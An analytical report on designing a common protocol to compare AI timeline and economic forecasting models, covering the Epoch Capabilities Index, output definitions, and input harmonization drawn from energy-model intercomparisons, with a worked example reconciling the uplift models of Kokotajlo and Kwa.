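*AI company revenue* is the best measured of these quantities because companies keep accounts, but only the AI Futures Model uses it to forecast capability. In December 2025 the group estimated revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Besides capability, revenue depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells rather than keeps for research. An Automated Coder used only inside the company might generate no direct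 revenue.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The remaining candidate is the ECI, which has the advantage of covering many kinds of task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They suppose that an AI's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ( α × (C − D) )

C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that Kwa uses. An AI whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, an AI scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

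A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The first fit used 1,324 scores from 179 AIs on 38 benchmarks. Two AIs that never took the same test can still be compared through other AIs that took both tests. This lets the method link old benchmarks that are trivial for today's AIs to new ones that old AIs would have failed completely.

Adding 10 to every C and every D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each AI. Scores can shift slightly when new data arrive, even for an AI whose own results haven't changed. A protocol would have to name both the index and its version. According to its *Publications* page, Epoch AI moved in November 2026 to a Bayesian version that gives better estimates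 of uncertainty.

Other data support the ranking. A similar but simpler method, applied to a separate collection of benchmark results described in *Messier* (2026), ranks 74 AIs in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84). This tests only the order of the AIs, but forecasters need the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ: modelling assumptions fix the size of a point, so ten points at one place on the scale may not be the same increase in ability as ten points elsewhere.

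A single number also hides specialization. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Developers can train models for the tests, too. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six AIs on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI.

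The index is less precise at the top of the scale because few benchmarks are hard enough. In Epoch AI's data, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro is about seven points wide. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the interval covers about six months of progress.

*Converting to and from ECI.* When the index came out, five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project puts current growth at 15 points a year, which would mean a doubling every four months, close to the 3.6 months reported in November. The agreement is encouraging, but the two measures may share faults. Both began rising faster in 2024, and the critic who compares ECI to IQ suggests that the way people build benchmarks might explain both accelerations.

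The AI Futures Model converts effective compute to ECI with a straight line:

ECI = 161 + 15 × (growth in log effective compute since August 2026) / (its present growth per year)

The forecasters chose 161 and 15 to match the index and its growth at the time. Each year's worth of progress at the present pace adds 15 points. Because this relationship is assumed, the model's ECI path adds no information to its effective compute path. The conversion would still be useful to a convener, because dividing by each model's own present growth removes much of the difference between definitions of effective compute.

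ECI is a reasonable common scale for the next few years of a forecast but a poor one for the end of it. In Kwa's model, with parameters at the middle of their ranges, 99% automation takes about 5.7 years' worth of progress from January 2026. That is 85 ECI points, more than four times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, 85 points is 17 doublings, which would lengthen Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to nearly 800 working years. Nobody has any evidence about how AI performs on tasks that long.

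### Economic outputs

Goldman Sachs's figure of 1.5 points a year for US labour productivity growth comes from a 2023 report that, as Cunningham records, also forecasts a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years. The 7% is a level effect, and converting it to an annual rate takes one line:

1.07^(1/10) − 1 = 0.0068, or about 0.7% a year

So a reader could take either 0.7 or 1.5 from the same report, depending on which sentence they copy. The conversion also depends on the period. If the 7% took twenty years, the annual rate would be 0.34%.

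An average growth rate doesn't show when the growth happens. Cunningham's table also includes the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that projects the effects of US policies. It expects AI to have added 1.5% to GDP by 2035, almost twice as much by 2055, and 3.7% by 2075. That averages 0.15 percentage points a year in the first decade, with a peak of 0.2 in 2032, and less than 0.04 a year in the last two decades. Reporting the level of GDP for each year avoids this problem because readers can then calculate growth over any period. The GDP levels also need a baseline, and the cleanest is a second run of the same model in which AI stays as it is now.

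GDP is a better required output than TFP because it includes the extra investment that AI causes. By the accounting formula from the first section, labour productivity growth is roughly 1.5 times TFP growth when capital keeps pace with output and α is one third. The OECD's estimates for the United States fit this, with 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth becoming 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. But the Bank for International Settlements assumes 1.5 points of productivity growth a year and finds GDP almost 30% higher after ten years, or about 2.6% a year, because its model includes links between industries that add to the gain. Multiplying by 1.5 would understate that result by a good deal.

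No comparable factor converts a result for one country, such as the Anthropic Institute's for the United States, into a result for the world, such as GATE's. The OECD expects gains in several other G7 countries to be up to 50% smaller than in the United States and Britain, and poorer countries may differ more. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a 10% gain there corresponds to a world gain of about 2.5% if no other country benefits and 10% if all countries benefit equally. Teams should name the region they cover, and nobody should plot national and world results on the same chart.

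### Conditions, distributions and "never"

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kwa's conclusion about superhuman researchers before 2036 has an exception for deliberate slowdowns. Grace and colleagues ruled out major disruption to science for one milestone and left the other open. A forecast with such a condition will usually give earlier dates than one without it:

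P(by 2030) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2030 if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2030 if slowdown)

Suppose a team gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody slows AI down and a 10% chance if somebody does. If it thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, its unconditional probability is 38%. A team that published only that figure might seem more sceptical about the technology than a team that published 50%, even if the two disagreed only about how likely a slowdown is.

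The required runs should all assume no deliberate slowdown, since few of the models can represent one. Teams with a view on how likely a slowdown is could report it separately. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to also show how timelines change under different investment or diplomatic choices, because a probability alone doesn't help anyone decide what to do. That seems right, but those comparisons belong in later scenarios.

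Every model should be asked to report more than a median. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, describes one of Kokotajlo's forecasts for TED-AI, which had a most likely year of 2028, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an interval from 3 to 100 years away. The medians are eight years apart, but both intervals include every year from about 2029 to 2050.

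Teams that run simulations can submit every run, and others could give a probability for each year. Nobody would then have to fit a curve through two or three published points, as Epoch AI did with Karnofsky's forecast.

Some runs don't reach a milestone by the final year, and how teams treat them can change the result. If 200 of 1,000 runs don't reach it, the median is the date of the 500th run to arrive, but a team that discards those 200 will report the date of the 400th. The protocol should require teams to keep these runs and report their share of the total. It should also distinguish them from cases where a model's equations rule the milestone out. In Kwa's model, AI never does 100% of the research under any parameters, so a zero probability of full automation there results from a modelling choice and isn't evidence of how likely full automation is.

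Finally, teams need to report outputs from the same run together. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, early arrival tended to go with fast takeoff. In 17% of all runs, better research taste alone made each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less than 70% as long as the one before. This happened in 35% of the runs with a superhuman coder in 2027. Separate distributions for the date and the speed would not have shown this link. GATE computes both capability and growth in each run, so its team could likewise report how fast the economy grows in the runs where automation comes early, which is more useful than separate medians for the two.

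### A short output list

The required list should probably have only three items, because a convener who asks for too much will get columns that are mostly empty. Cunningham's table of fourteen economic studies has a column for consumer surplus (the benefit to buyers beyond what they pay), and thirteen of its entries are "(not discussed)".

| Output, for each year | Models that could report it now |
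|---|---|
| **Required** | |
| Effective compute of the best AI, as a multiple of its level at the start | biological anchors, full takeoff model, GATE, Whitfill and colleagues, AI Futures Model, Kwa |
| Share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from a fixed list | full takeoff model, Kwa; AI Futures Model for coding |
| GDP compared with a run in which AI stays as it is now, with the region named | GATE, Korinek and colleagues |
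| **Optional** | |
| Time horizon at 50% and 80% success | METR's trend, Whitfill and colleagues, AI Futures Model |
| Parallel coding uplift | AI Futures Model; Kwa for research as a whole |
| Revenue of the leading AI company | AI Futures Model |
| TFP | Acemoglu, Korinek and colleagues |
| The team's own milestone, in its own words | all that have one |

ECI is not on the list because the convener can calculate it from effective compute, using one published formula for every model. The teams' original figures would stay available, so a reader who distrusts the formula could use another. People can check some of the optional outputs against measurements within a year or two, which will matter for scoring.

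Few if any of the models can produce results for all three required rows, and METR's trend can't produce any. "Not modelled" must therefore be an acceptable answer. Without it, a team might leave a blank that looks like a refusal, enter a zero that looks like a forecast, or add a hasty equation to fill the row. For example, Korinek and colleagues could answer "not modelled" for the share of AI research automated, and readers would see that their growth figures leave out any effect of AI on its own progress.

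## How much should inputs and assumptions be standardized?

A shared list of outputs makes results comparable, but it doesn't explain why they differ. If every team keeps its own inputs, nobody can tell whether two models disagree because of their equations or because one team used older data. If the protocol fixes everything, including the parameters people argue about, the teams run nearly the same model several times. Their results will agree mainly because of the convener's choices, which will hide the real uncertainty from readers. Energy modellers have run exercises close to both extremes.

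### Four power-sector models with the same inputs

Four teams with models of the US power sector standardized almost everything in a two-year project to compare their models. Each model finds the cheapest mix of power plants, batteries and transmission lines that meets demand up to 2050. *Harmonizing energy models for better climate policy* (Blackhurst, Wade and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, and *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models* (Schivley, Barone and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results.

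The teams separated scenarios, such as a national limit on emissions, from configurations. A configuration is the set of choices a user makes when setting up a model, such as whether a power plant closes at a fixed age or when it stops making money. The teams agreed on their assumptions and drew their data from one source, then ran a single scenario and looked for the cause of every large difference between the models' results. Most were errors in the data, configurations that differed by accident, or small differences in how the models handled investment periods and plant closures. The teams then repeated the comparison with more scenarios and configurations.

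After all this, total costs differed by only 0.2 to 0.3% between models. The models count costs differently, so Schivley and colleagues used one of the four to calculate the cost of every model's plan. Because all four models minimize cost, the close agreement mostly shows that they solved the same problem about equally well. That is a useful check on code and data, but weak evidence about how the real power system will develop.

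Across models and configurations, costs stayed within about 10% of each other, while the plans and their emissions varied a lot. Under current policies, letting plants close when they lost money removed about half of coal capacity at once. Adding realistic limits on how plants start and stop raised emissions by 4 to 10% under current policies and lowered them by 8 to 12% from 2040 under the emissions limit. The teams would have missed these effects if they had agreed to test only one configuration.

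Harmonizing also spread a mistake. Schivley and colleagues took the 2027 emissions target, 847 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, from the 2025 entry in an earlier study; the correct figure was 494 million. All the models shared the wrong target, so comparing their results could not have exposed the error.

### Common scenarios with different inputs

Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum left far more to the teams in its study 37. Every team had to model US carbon dioxide emissions reaching net zero by 2050, and the organizers encouraged the teams to use common figures for population and economic growth. Each team chose its own assumptions about technology costs, fuel prices and consumer behaviour.

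*Evolving electricity supply and demand to achieve net-zero emissions* (Gao, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 17 models. Electricity supplied about 20% of the energy that US consumers and businesses used in 2020. By 2050, its share ranged from 17% to 63% across the models, and total electricity use had grown by between 24% and 176%. *Policy implications of net-zero emissions* (Bistline, Binsted and colleagues, 2025) covers the 14 models that ran the economy-wide scenarios. In 2050, the economy still emitted between 800 million and 3 billion tonnes a year, which forests and carbon removal had to offset. The protocol required all the models to reach the same net total, so they differed in how they reached it.

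In study 37, Gao and colleagues deliberately did not harmonize the inputs, because they wanted to show the range of expert opinion. As a result, nobody can say how much of the range from 17% to 63% comes from the equations and how much from assumptions about costs. Harmonization also does not explain the whole difference between this study and the four-team project, since study 37 covered the entire economy and included several kinds of model.

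### Adding shared inputs in layers

A third design shows the effect of harmonization more directly by standardizing inputs in steps and rerunning the models after each one. *Challenges in the harmonisation of global integrated assessment models* (Giarola, Mittal et al., 2021) compared six models in this way. The teams first ran them with their own assumptions, then adopted common figures for population and GDP, then common technology costs, and finally as many climate policies from a shared list as each model could represent.

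The range for carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 narrowed by almost 80%, from 37–47.3 billion tonnes to 36.8–39 billion. Some narrowing was inevitable because the shared policies included caps on emissions, the output that the teams were comparing. The models also still differed in the details behind total emissions. For example, electricity use in transport rose in two models and fell in a third.

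| Study | What the teams shared | Spread that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Schivley and colleagues, 4 models | nearly all inputs, and the configuration in each comparison | 0.2–0.3% in total cost; about 10% across all configurations |
| Giarola and colleagues, 6 models | population, GDP, technology costs and policies, as far as each model allowed | 36.8–39 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2030 |
| Gao and colleagues, 17 models | emissions target, with guidance on population and growth | electricity's share of energy in 2050: 17–63% |

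How much agreement an exercise finds also depends on which outputs it compares. *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled* (Dekker, Hof and colleagues, 2023) divided the variation among 1,152 scenarios into parts due to the climate target, the model and other assumptions. The target explained most of the variation in emissions and fossil fuel use, while the choice of model explained most of the variation in the technologies that replace fossil fuels. Models of AI timelines could likewise give the same date for a milestone but differ on whether more chips or better software will lead to it, so a convener should compare these intermediate steps as well as the dates.

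### Sorting the inputs into three groups

Forest modellers have a sensible way to divide inputs, and AI modellers could divide theirs similarly. In *How the future of the global forest sink depends on timber demand*, the models share data on forest area in 2015 and projections of population and growth. Each model keeps its own assumptions about how much timber and carbon a forest yields, and computes its own timber prices.

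| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Measured history | past training compute, chip prices, benchmark scores | all teams use the same data |
| Future paths | growth in compute, investment and research staff | the protocol sets several scenarios |
| Contested parameters | returns to research, substitution between tasks | teams keep their own values, then vary them one at a time |

Models that start from different historical data will produce different projections, even if they agree about everything else. In one scenario in *Taking stock of national climate policies*, the range of emissions across models in 2030 was only 50% larger than the range in 2015, the starting year. For an AI intercomparison, most of the shared historical data could come from the public databases of training compute, hardware, investment and computing clusters that Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes.

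The convener would have to freeze one version of the data and replace it for each new round. Giarola and colleagues found that the standard projections of population and GDP had drifted from the actual figures between 2010 and 2020, so they built a new set. AI data go out of date much faster. Some information can't go into a shared dataset, so only a modeller's native run could take account of it. In December 2025, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that private information was pushing him towards earlier dates.

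Estimates of past software progress are too far apart to treat it as measured history. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, so efficiency grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year. Thomas Kwa's model starts with efficiency growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Over five years, the lowest of these rates multiplies efficiency by 13 and the highest by about 3,100. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in the rate, since the studies cover earlier years. Until there are better measurements, past software progress belongs with the contested parameters.

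Nobody knows how fast compute will grow, so the protocol should include several growth paths. Epoch AI has conservative, median and aggressive scenarios for the number of large AI models that developers will have trained by 2030, and an exercise could use three similar paths for compute. The inputs in each path must be consistent with each other. For example, if spending on chips doubles every year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, purchases of compute must grow 2.6-fold a year.

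The paths should also have a value for every year. Wei (2021), in *Smoothing a reference pathway based on discrete exogenous projections*, notes that energy scenarios often give figures only every five or ten years, which leaves modellers to fill the gaps. Compute that grows 2.6-fold a year increases 119-fold in five years, so two teams that filled such a gap differently could have very different values for the years in between.

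Sarma and colleagues point out that the rate and ceiling of research automation in Davidson's full takeoff model are highly uncertain and dominate its output. A convener who set common values for all participants would therefore largely determine the results. There is also no good evidence for a common value of the returns to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says these returns still need to be measured outside periods of steady growth, and proposes surveys and field experiments inside AI companies to better estimate the main parameters.

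Parameters with the same name can also measure different things. For example, the returns to research, λ/β, in the long run equal the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the initial growth rates in Kwa's model had held for a long time, λ/β would be 2.3 with effort measured as labour and 1.7 with effort measured as compute. GATE measures effort in dollars, which would give a third value.

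Teams therefore can't simply copy this parameter's value from one model to another. It is safer for each team to lower its own value by, say, 25% and report how much the result changes.

### When compute is an input to one model and an output of another

The AI Futures Model takes compute as an input, while GATE calculates it from its planner's investment. The AI Futures Model also tracks a single company's hardware, whereas GATE tracks the whole world's. The protocol therefore has to specify the leading company's share of the world's AI compute before both models can use the same compute path.

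Climate economists often find that one model's input is another model's output. In Giarola and colleagues' exercise, three models took fossil fuel prices as inputs, while the others computed them or left them out. One model computed its own technology costs, which were supposed to be a shared input. Modellers can deal with such a mismatch in three ways.

The simplest method is to *override the variable*. *The Effects on Energy Markets of Achieving a 1.5 °C Scenario* takes GDP and the oil price from one model and uses them as fixed inputs in another. GATE is well suited to this because its parts can run separately. A team could feed the protocol's compute path directly into the part that turns compute into automation and see how much growth follows.

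Overriding GATE's compute path removes its investment loop. The team also has to subtract the cost of the prescribed chips from the economy's output, or the compute will be free in the model. The prescribed path may not suit the resulting economy. Giarola and colleagues mention the same difficulty with fuel prices taken from an outside scenario, which can be inconsistent with a model's fuel demand.

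The team could instead *calibrate the model*, adjusting its parameters until its compute path matches the protocol's. *Assessment of mitigation strategies as tools for risk management under future uncertainties* adjusted three models this way to match a fourth on GDP, energy use and emissions. Calibration keeps the investment loop, but many different adjustments can produce the same path. GATE's team might make rapid expansion more expensive, or add a tax on chips. Both could match the protocol's compute up to 2030 and then lead to different growth, because the extra costs of rapid expansion fade when expansion slows, while the tax still applies.

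The adjustments would also have to be very large, because GATE's planner spends far more on AI than the world does, even with the restraints on spending that Potlogea and Ho tested. A version of GATE adjusted to match actual spending might behave quite differently from the model that Epoch AI published.

The last option is to *report the mismatch*. GATE's team leaves the model unchanged and publishes its compute path next to the protocol's. This takes almost no work, and the gap shows how far the planner's investment is from what other people consider plausible. But GATE's growth figures are then based on a different amount of compute from the other models' figures.

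The AI Futures Project can avoid this problem by running its own model on GATE's compute path, since its model accepts any such path. Both models then use the same compute, without disabling anything in either. Modellers can also pass results in both directions. The two models in *Energy transformation cost for the Japanese mid-century strategy* exchange results repeatedly, and they nearly agree by the second round.

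An exercise could use two of these remedies together. The GATE team would report the mismatch in its native run and override compute in its harmonized runs. The other teams could add GATE's path as an extra scenario. The protocol should allow calibration if a team lists every parameter it changed, but shouldn't require it.

### A protocol in four tiers

These choices fit into a sequence of runs in which each tier shares more than the one before.

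| Tier | What all teams share | What the results reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Native run | only the definitions of the outputs | the full disagreement |
| Shared history | past data | how much came from old or inconsistent data |
| Shared scenarios | past data and future paths | how much came from different expectations about compute, money and staff |
| Single-parameter swaps | the same, with one parameter changed at a time | which contested parameters matter most in each model |

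*Native run.* This is the only run that states what a team believes. It also gives the starting point for measuring every later change.

In a shared-history run, where every team uses the same historical data, a model may perform worse because its parameters were tuned to different data. Folberth, Elliott and colleagues (2019) found in *Parameterization-induced uncertainties and impacts of crop management harmonization* that giving crop models the same inputs sometimes moved their results further apart, possibly because errors in the inputs and parameters had been cancelling each other out. Teams should therefore submit the shared-history run twice, once with their old parameters and once after retuning.

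If every team runs the same set of scenarios, the convener can compare how strongly the models respond to changes in inputs as well as what they predict. Harmsen (2021) describes diagnostic indicators of this kind for integrated assessment models. In study 37, for example, Bistline and colleagues found that each dollar added to the carbon price cut emissions by 0.06% in one model and 0.31% in another. For AI timelines, the indicator could be the number of months by which a milestone's predicted date moves when compute growth halves. This works even if the teams report different milestones, although the date of a later milestone will usually move more.

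*Single-parameter swaps.* The AI Futures Project did something similar when it compared its old and new models. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the new model's date for a superhuman coder was five years later than the old one's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the gap as follows:

- About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before it can do all the coding. The old model had overestimated this effect, partly because of a bug.
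- About one year came from slower growth in compute and staff.
- About one year came from counting the compute that experiments need.
- About one year came from other changes to the parameters.

Using the same compute and staff paths in both models would therefore have closed only about a fifth of the gap. The rest came from differences in equations and parameters, even though the same group built both models.

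The size of each part can depend on the order in which the changes are made. For instance, slower compute growth delays the date by more if AI's help with research is also weak. One solution is to run every combination. *Energy transformation cost for the Japanese mid-century strategy* used 32 scenarios to cover every combination of switching detailed data on or off for each of five sectors. Five contested parameters with two values each would also need 32 runs, which is reasonable for models that run quickly.

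Some parameters only make sense together. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating growth of time horizons in his model with a steady exponential, the arrival of the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. But he doubted that he should have kept the other parameters fixed, because under an exponential trend he would interpret time horizons differently and might change the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder. The 2034 date therefore shows how sensitive the model is and should not be quoted as a forecast. Whenever an exercise replaces a team's assumption, the team should be able to note which other parameters it might also change.

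Modelers can transfer whole groups of settings only between closely related models. Folberth and colleagues transferred settings for soil, water, nutrients and crop management step by step from one crop model to another. They could do this because both models used the same core program. Kokotajlo and Lifland could do the same because they share a model, but Kwa and GATE's team could exchange much less.

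### The case against harmonizing

The best argument against harmonizing is that a team's inputs are part of its forecast. A team that expects high returns to AI research may also expect investors to respond with more money. If it has to use a slower compute path, its model will produce a forecast that neither the team nor anyone else believes. Shared inputs also remove uncertainty about the inputs from the results, and that uncertainty is large for AI. All the spread in the growth rates that Korinek and colleagues calculated from their survey came from differences in people's expectations, so a single shared set of expectations would have produced just one growth rate.

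Harmonizing can also make the models themselves more alike. The power-sector teams extended their models during the project until most could run nearly every configuration. They considered this an improvement, and it probably was for four models of the same kind. But Folberth and colleagues found that the average of several crop models matched reported harvests better when it included models with different structures. If AI teams copied each other's equations to make comparison easier, they might lose that benefit.

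Energy modellers have no fixed rule about standardizing inputs. *EMF 35 JMIP study for Japan's long-term climate and energy policy* reports that the Energy Modeling Forum's earlier studies normally let teams choose their own basic inputs. The Japanese study fixed GDP and population because its organizers wanted to examine the structure of the models.

The argument against harmonization is convincing for headline forecasts, so the convener should publish the native runs as the teams' views and label the harmonized runs as experiments. It is a much weaker reason to skip the harmonized runs, because without them the AI exercise would end up like study 37, with a wide range of results that nobody can explain.

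A more practical objection is the time it takes. Four teams with similar models and a common source of data needed two years, and the AI models have much less in common. If the teams have time for only one run beyond the native one, it should probably be the run with shared history. Teams can do that run without agreeing about the future, and newer data alone moved the full takeoff model's date by about ten years.

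## What would a small first round show?

A first round could be as small as two or three models, one shared output and one changed input. Parts of the timeline models reduce to short formulas, so a reader can work through such a round by hand and see what kind of result it gives. The example here does this with simplified versions of published models. It leaves out most of what the teams' code computes, and the teams have not checked it, so its dates are not their forecasts.

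### The three-parameter uplift model

The simplest of the models comes from the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. It assumes that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives programmers no help, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI adds:

uplift − 1 = (present uplift − 1) × 2^(months from now / doubling time)

Daniel Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder (AC). Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

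log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028, the same month that Lifland and colleagues got from their online calculator.

The doubling time matters a great deal, and the evidence for it is mostly self-reported. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project thought Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to Eli Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both suspected the true figure was longer.

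Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. A bigger worry is that the earlier survey figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean from an internal survey.

A survey that METR (2026) published in May allows a second check. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The first two figures imply that the gain from AI (the multiplier minus 1) doubles every 6.9 months, and the last two imply that it doubles every 20.5 months.

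| Source of the rate | Doubling time of uplift − 1 | Months from uplift 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic surveys, uncorrected | 2.0 | 8 |
| Anthropic surveys, corrected for Mythos Preview | 3.5 | 15 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 5 | 21 |
| METR survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 6.9 | 29 |
| METR survey, forecast to March 2027 | 20.5 | 87 |

The last row probably deserves the least weight, because the respondents were guessing about tools they had not used. Even without it, the time to an AC ranges from eight months to almost two and a half years.

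The present uplift is uncertain too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. In a July note with which some others at METR disagree, Kwa (2026) calculates how much more an hour of coding would now produce, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code. The increase is eightfold if they still do, 23-fold if they now spend 17% of their time coding, and 4.2-fold if they spend 95%.

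Starting from an uplift of 8, the three-parameter model reaches the AC in seven months. But much of the new code may be longer than it needs to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and puts the AC about a year away. People also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 looks low compared with these, but not unreasonable, since METR's measurements were even lower.

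### Kwa's model has the same form

Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR looks quite different, because it starts from effective compute and the share of research tasks that AI can do. Its uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is that share, so

uplift − 1 = 1/(1 − f) − 1 = f/(1 − f)

Kwa makes f a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute. For any logistic function, f/(1 − f) is an exponential, which gives

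uplift − 1 = (C × S / E)^v

C is compute, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. If C and S grow exponentially, uplift minus 1 does too, exactly as in the three-parameter model. Its doubling time in months is

12 × ln 2 × (1/v) / ln(yearly growth factor of C × S)

If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in January 2026, and 1/v is 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range, the doubling time is 9.2 months. Uplift then rises from 2 to 20 in 39 months, by November 2029. It reaches 100, which corresponds to Kwa's own milestone of 99% automation, after 61 months, in September 2031.

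Kwa's model can start from an uplift of 2 without any forcing. The middle of the range for f in January 2026 is 0.375, which gives an uplift of 1.6, and this grows to 2.05 by mid-August.

### One rate and one threshold

The two published milestones are 40 months apart. Since the simplified models share one equation, the whole gap must come from differences in the doubling time and the threshold. The table gives the number of months to reach each threshold at each doubling time.

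| | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 9.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift of 20 (95% automation) | 21 | 39 |
| Uplift of 100 (99% automation) | 33 | 61 |

Changing the rate first attributes 18 months to the rate and 22 to the threshold. Changing the threshold first attributes 28 months to the rate and 12 to the threshold. The ratios are easier to interpret because they are the same in either order. The slower rate makes the wait 1.85 times as long, and the higher threshold makes it 1.56 times as long.

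In this case, the choice between forecasting from uplift and forecasting from automation explains none of the gap, so teams should argue about 1/v instead. Setting 1/v to 1.54 in Kwa's model reproduces Kokotajlo's doubling time. That value is just inside Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2 but outside the range of 2.1 to 4.2 that Kwa's colleague David Rein preferred. Over Kwa's full range, the doubling time runs from 4.9 to 13.6 months, and the time to reach an uplift of 20 runs from 21 to 58 months.

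The parameter v determines how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 50% of research tasks to doing 73%. The factor is e^(1/v), which is 4.7 if 1/v is 1.54 and 17 if 1/v is 2.85. Researchers could look for evidence on this factor by giving older models the tasks that people now hand to newer ones.

Alternatively, the two forecasters may differ about how fast effective compute is growing now. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. With that slope, 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute doubles the horizon about every seven months, the pace from 2019 to 2025. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, would need effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. In Kwa's formula, uplift minus 1 would then double every 4.7 months, close to Kokotajlo's five. The slope comes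 from only two families of models, and 160-fold growth is hard to believe, so this is only weak evidence that Kwa's January inputs partly explain the slower rate. A run with shared history would show how much they explain.

### Where the match is only approximate

Uplift refers to coding in the three-parameter model and to all AI research in Kwa's, so an uplift of 20 means less in the first than in the second. Kwa's July note calculates that if researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises with the square root of the coding speedup. A coding uplift of 20 is then a research uplift of about 4.5.

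To get a research uplift of 20, the three-parameter model would need a coding uplift of 400. It takes 43 months to reach that, four more than Kwa's model needs. Before the conversion, it took 18 months fewer than Kwa's model. The 43 months is probably too long, because AI also helps with other parts of research. The conversion also applies to serial uplift (each person working faster), while 1/(1 − f) is a parallel uplift (as if there were more people). But if the conversion is even roughly right, much of the apparent disagreement about speed comes from using "uplift" for both coding and research.

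Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because it also depends on compute. Kwa cites Greenblatt's suggestion that progress rises with labour uplift to the power 0.55. By that rule, a coding uplift of 20 with no other help would make AI progress only 2.3 times as fast.

A small change to the automation curve would also break the match. Kwa's curve approaches 100% without reaching it, while the AI Futures Model's curve for coding levels off at 105%, a figure that Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. Putting the 105% ceiling into Kwa's formula, with everything else unchanged, has these effects:

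| Milestone | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 105% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% automation | 39 months | 31 months |
| 99% automation | 61 months | 39 months |
| 100% automation | never | 41 months |

Neither team uses this hybrid, but it is a good example of a swap that a first round should include, because nobody has measured the ceiling and it moves the 99% date by almost two years. The ceiling matters much less for the 95% milestone, which is a reason to report both thresholds.

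### Halving the growth of compute

Suppose that a convener now gets the models to agree. Every team adopts the same history, and all the models start from an uplift of 2 with a doubling time of 9.2 months. All of them reach an uplift of 20 in 39 months. The convener then asks for one more run, in which compute's growth rate halves immediately, from 2.6-fold to 1.61-fold a year. (The growth rate here is the logarithm, so two years of the new growth equal one year of the old.)

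The three-parameter model has no compute input, so it still gives 39 months. In Kwa's formula, if software keeps improving fivefold a year, slower compute growth lengthens the doubling time to 11.4 months and the wait to 48 months.

In Kwa's full model, however, software progress would slow, because researchers need compute for experiments. In the long run, cutting the growth rate of compute by one point cuts the growth rate of software by ζ/β points. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, ζ/β is about 1.06, and software growth falls from fivefold to threefold a year. If this fall were immediate, the wait would be 64 months. A gradual fall would shorten the wait somewhat, and losing some AI help with research would lengthen it.

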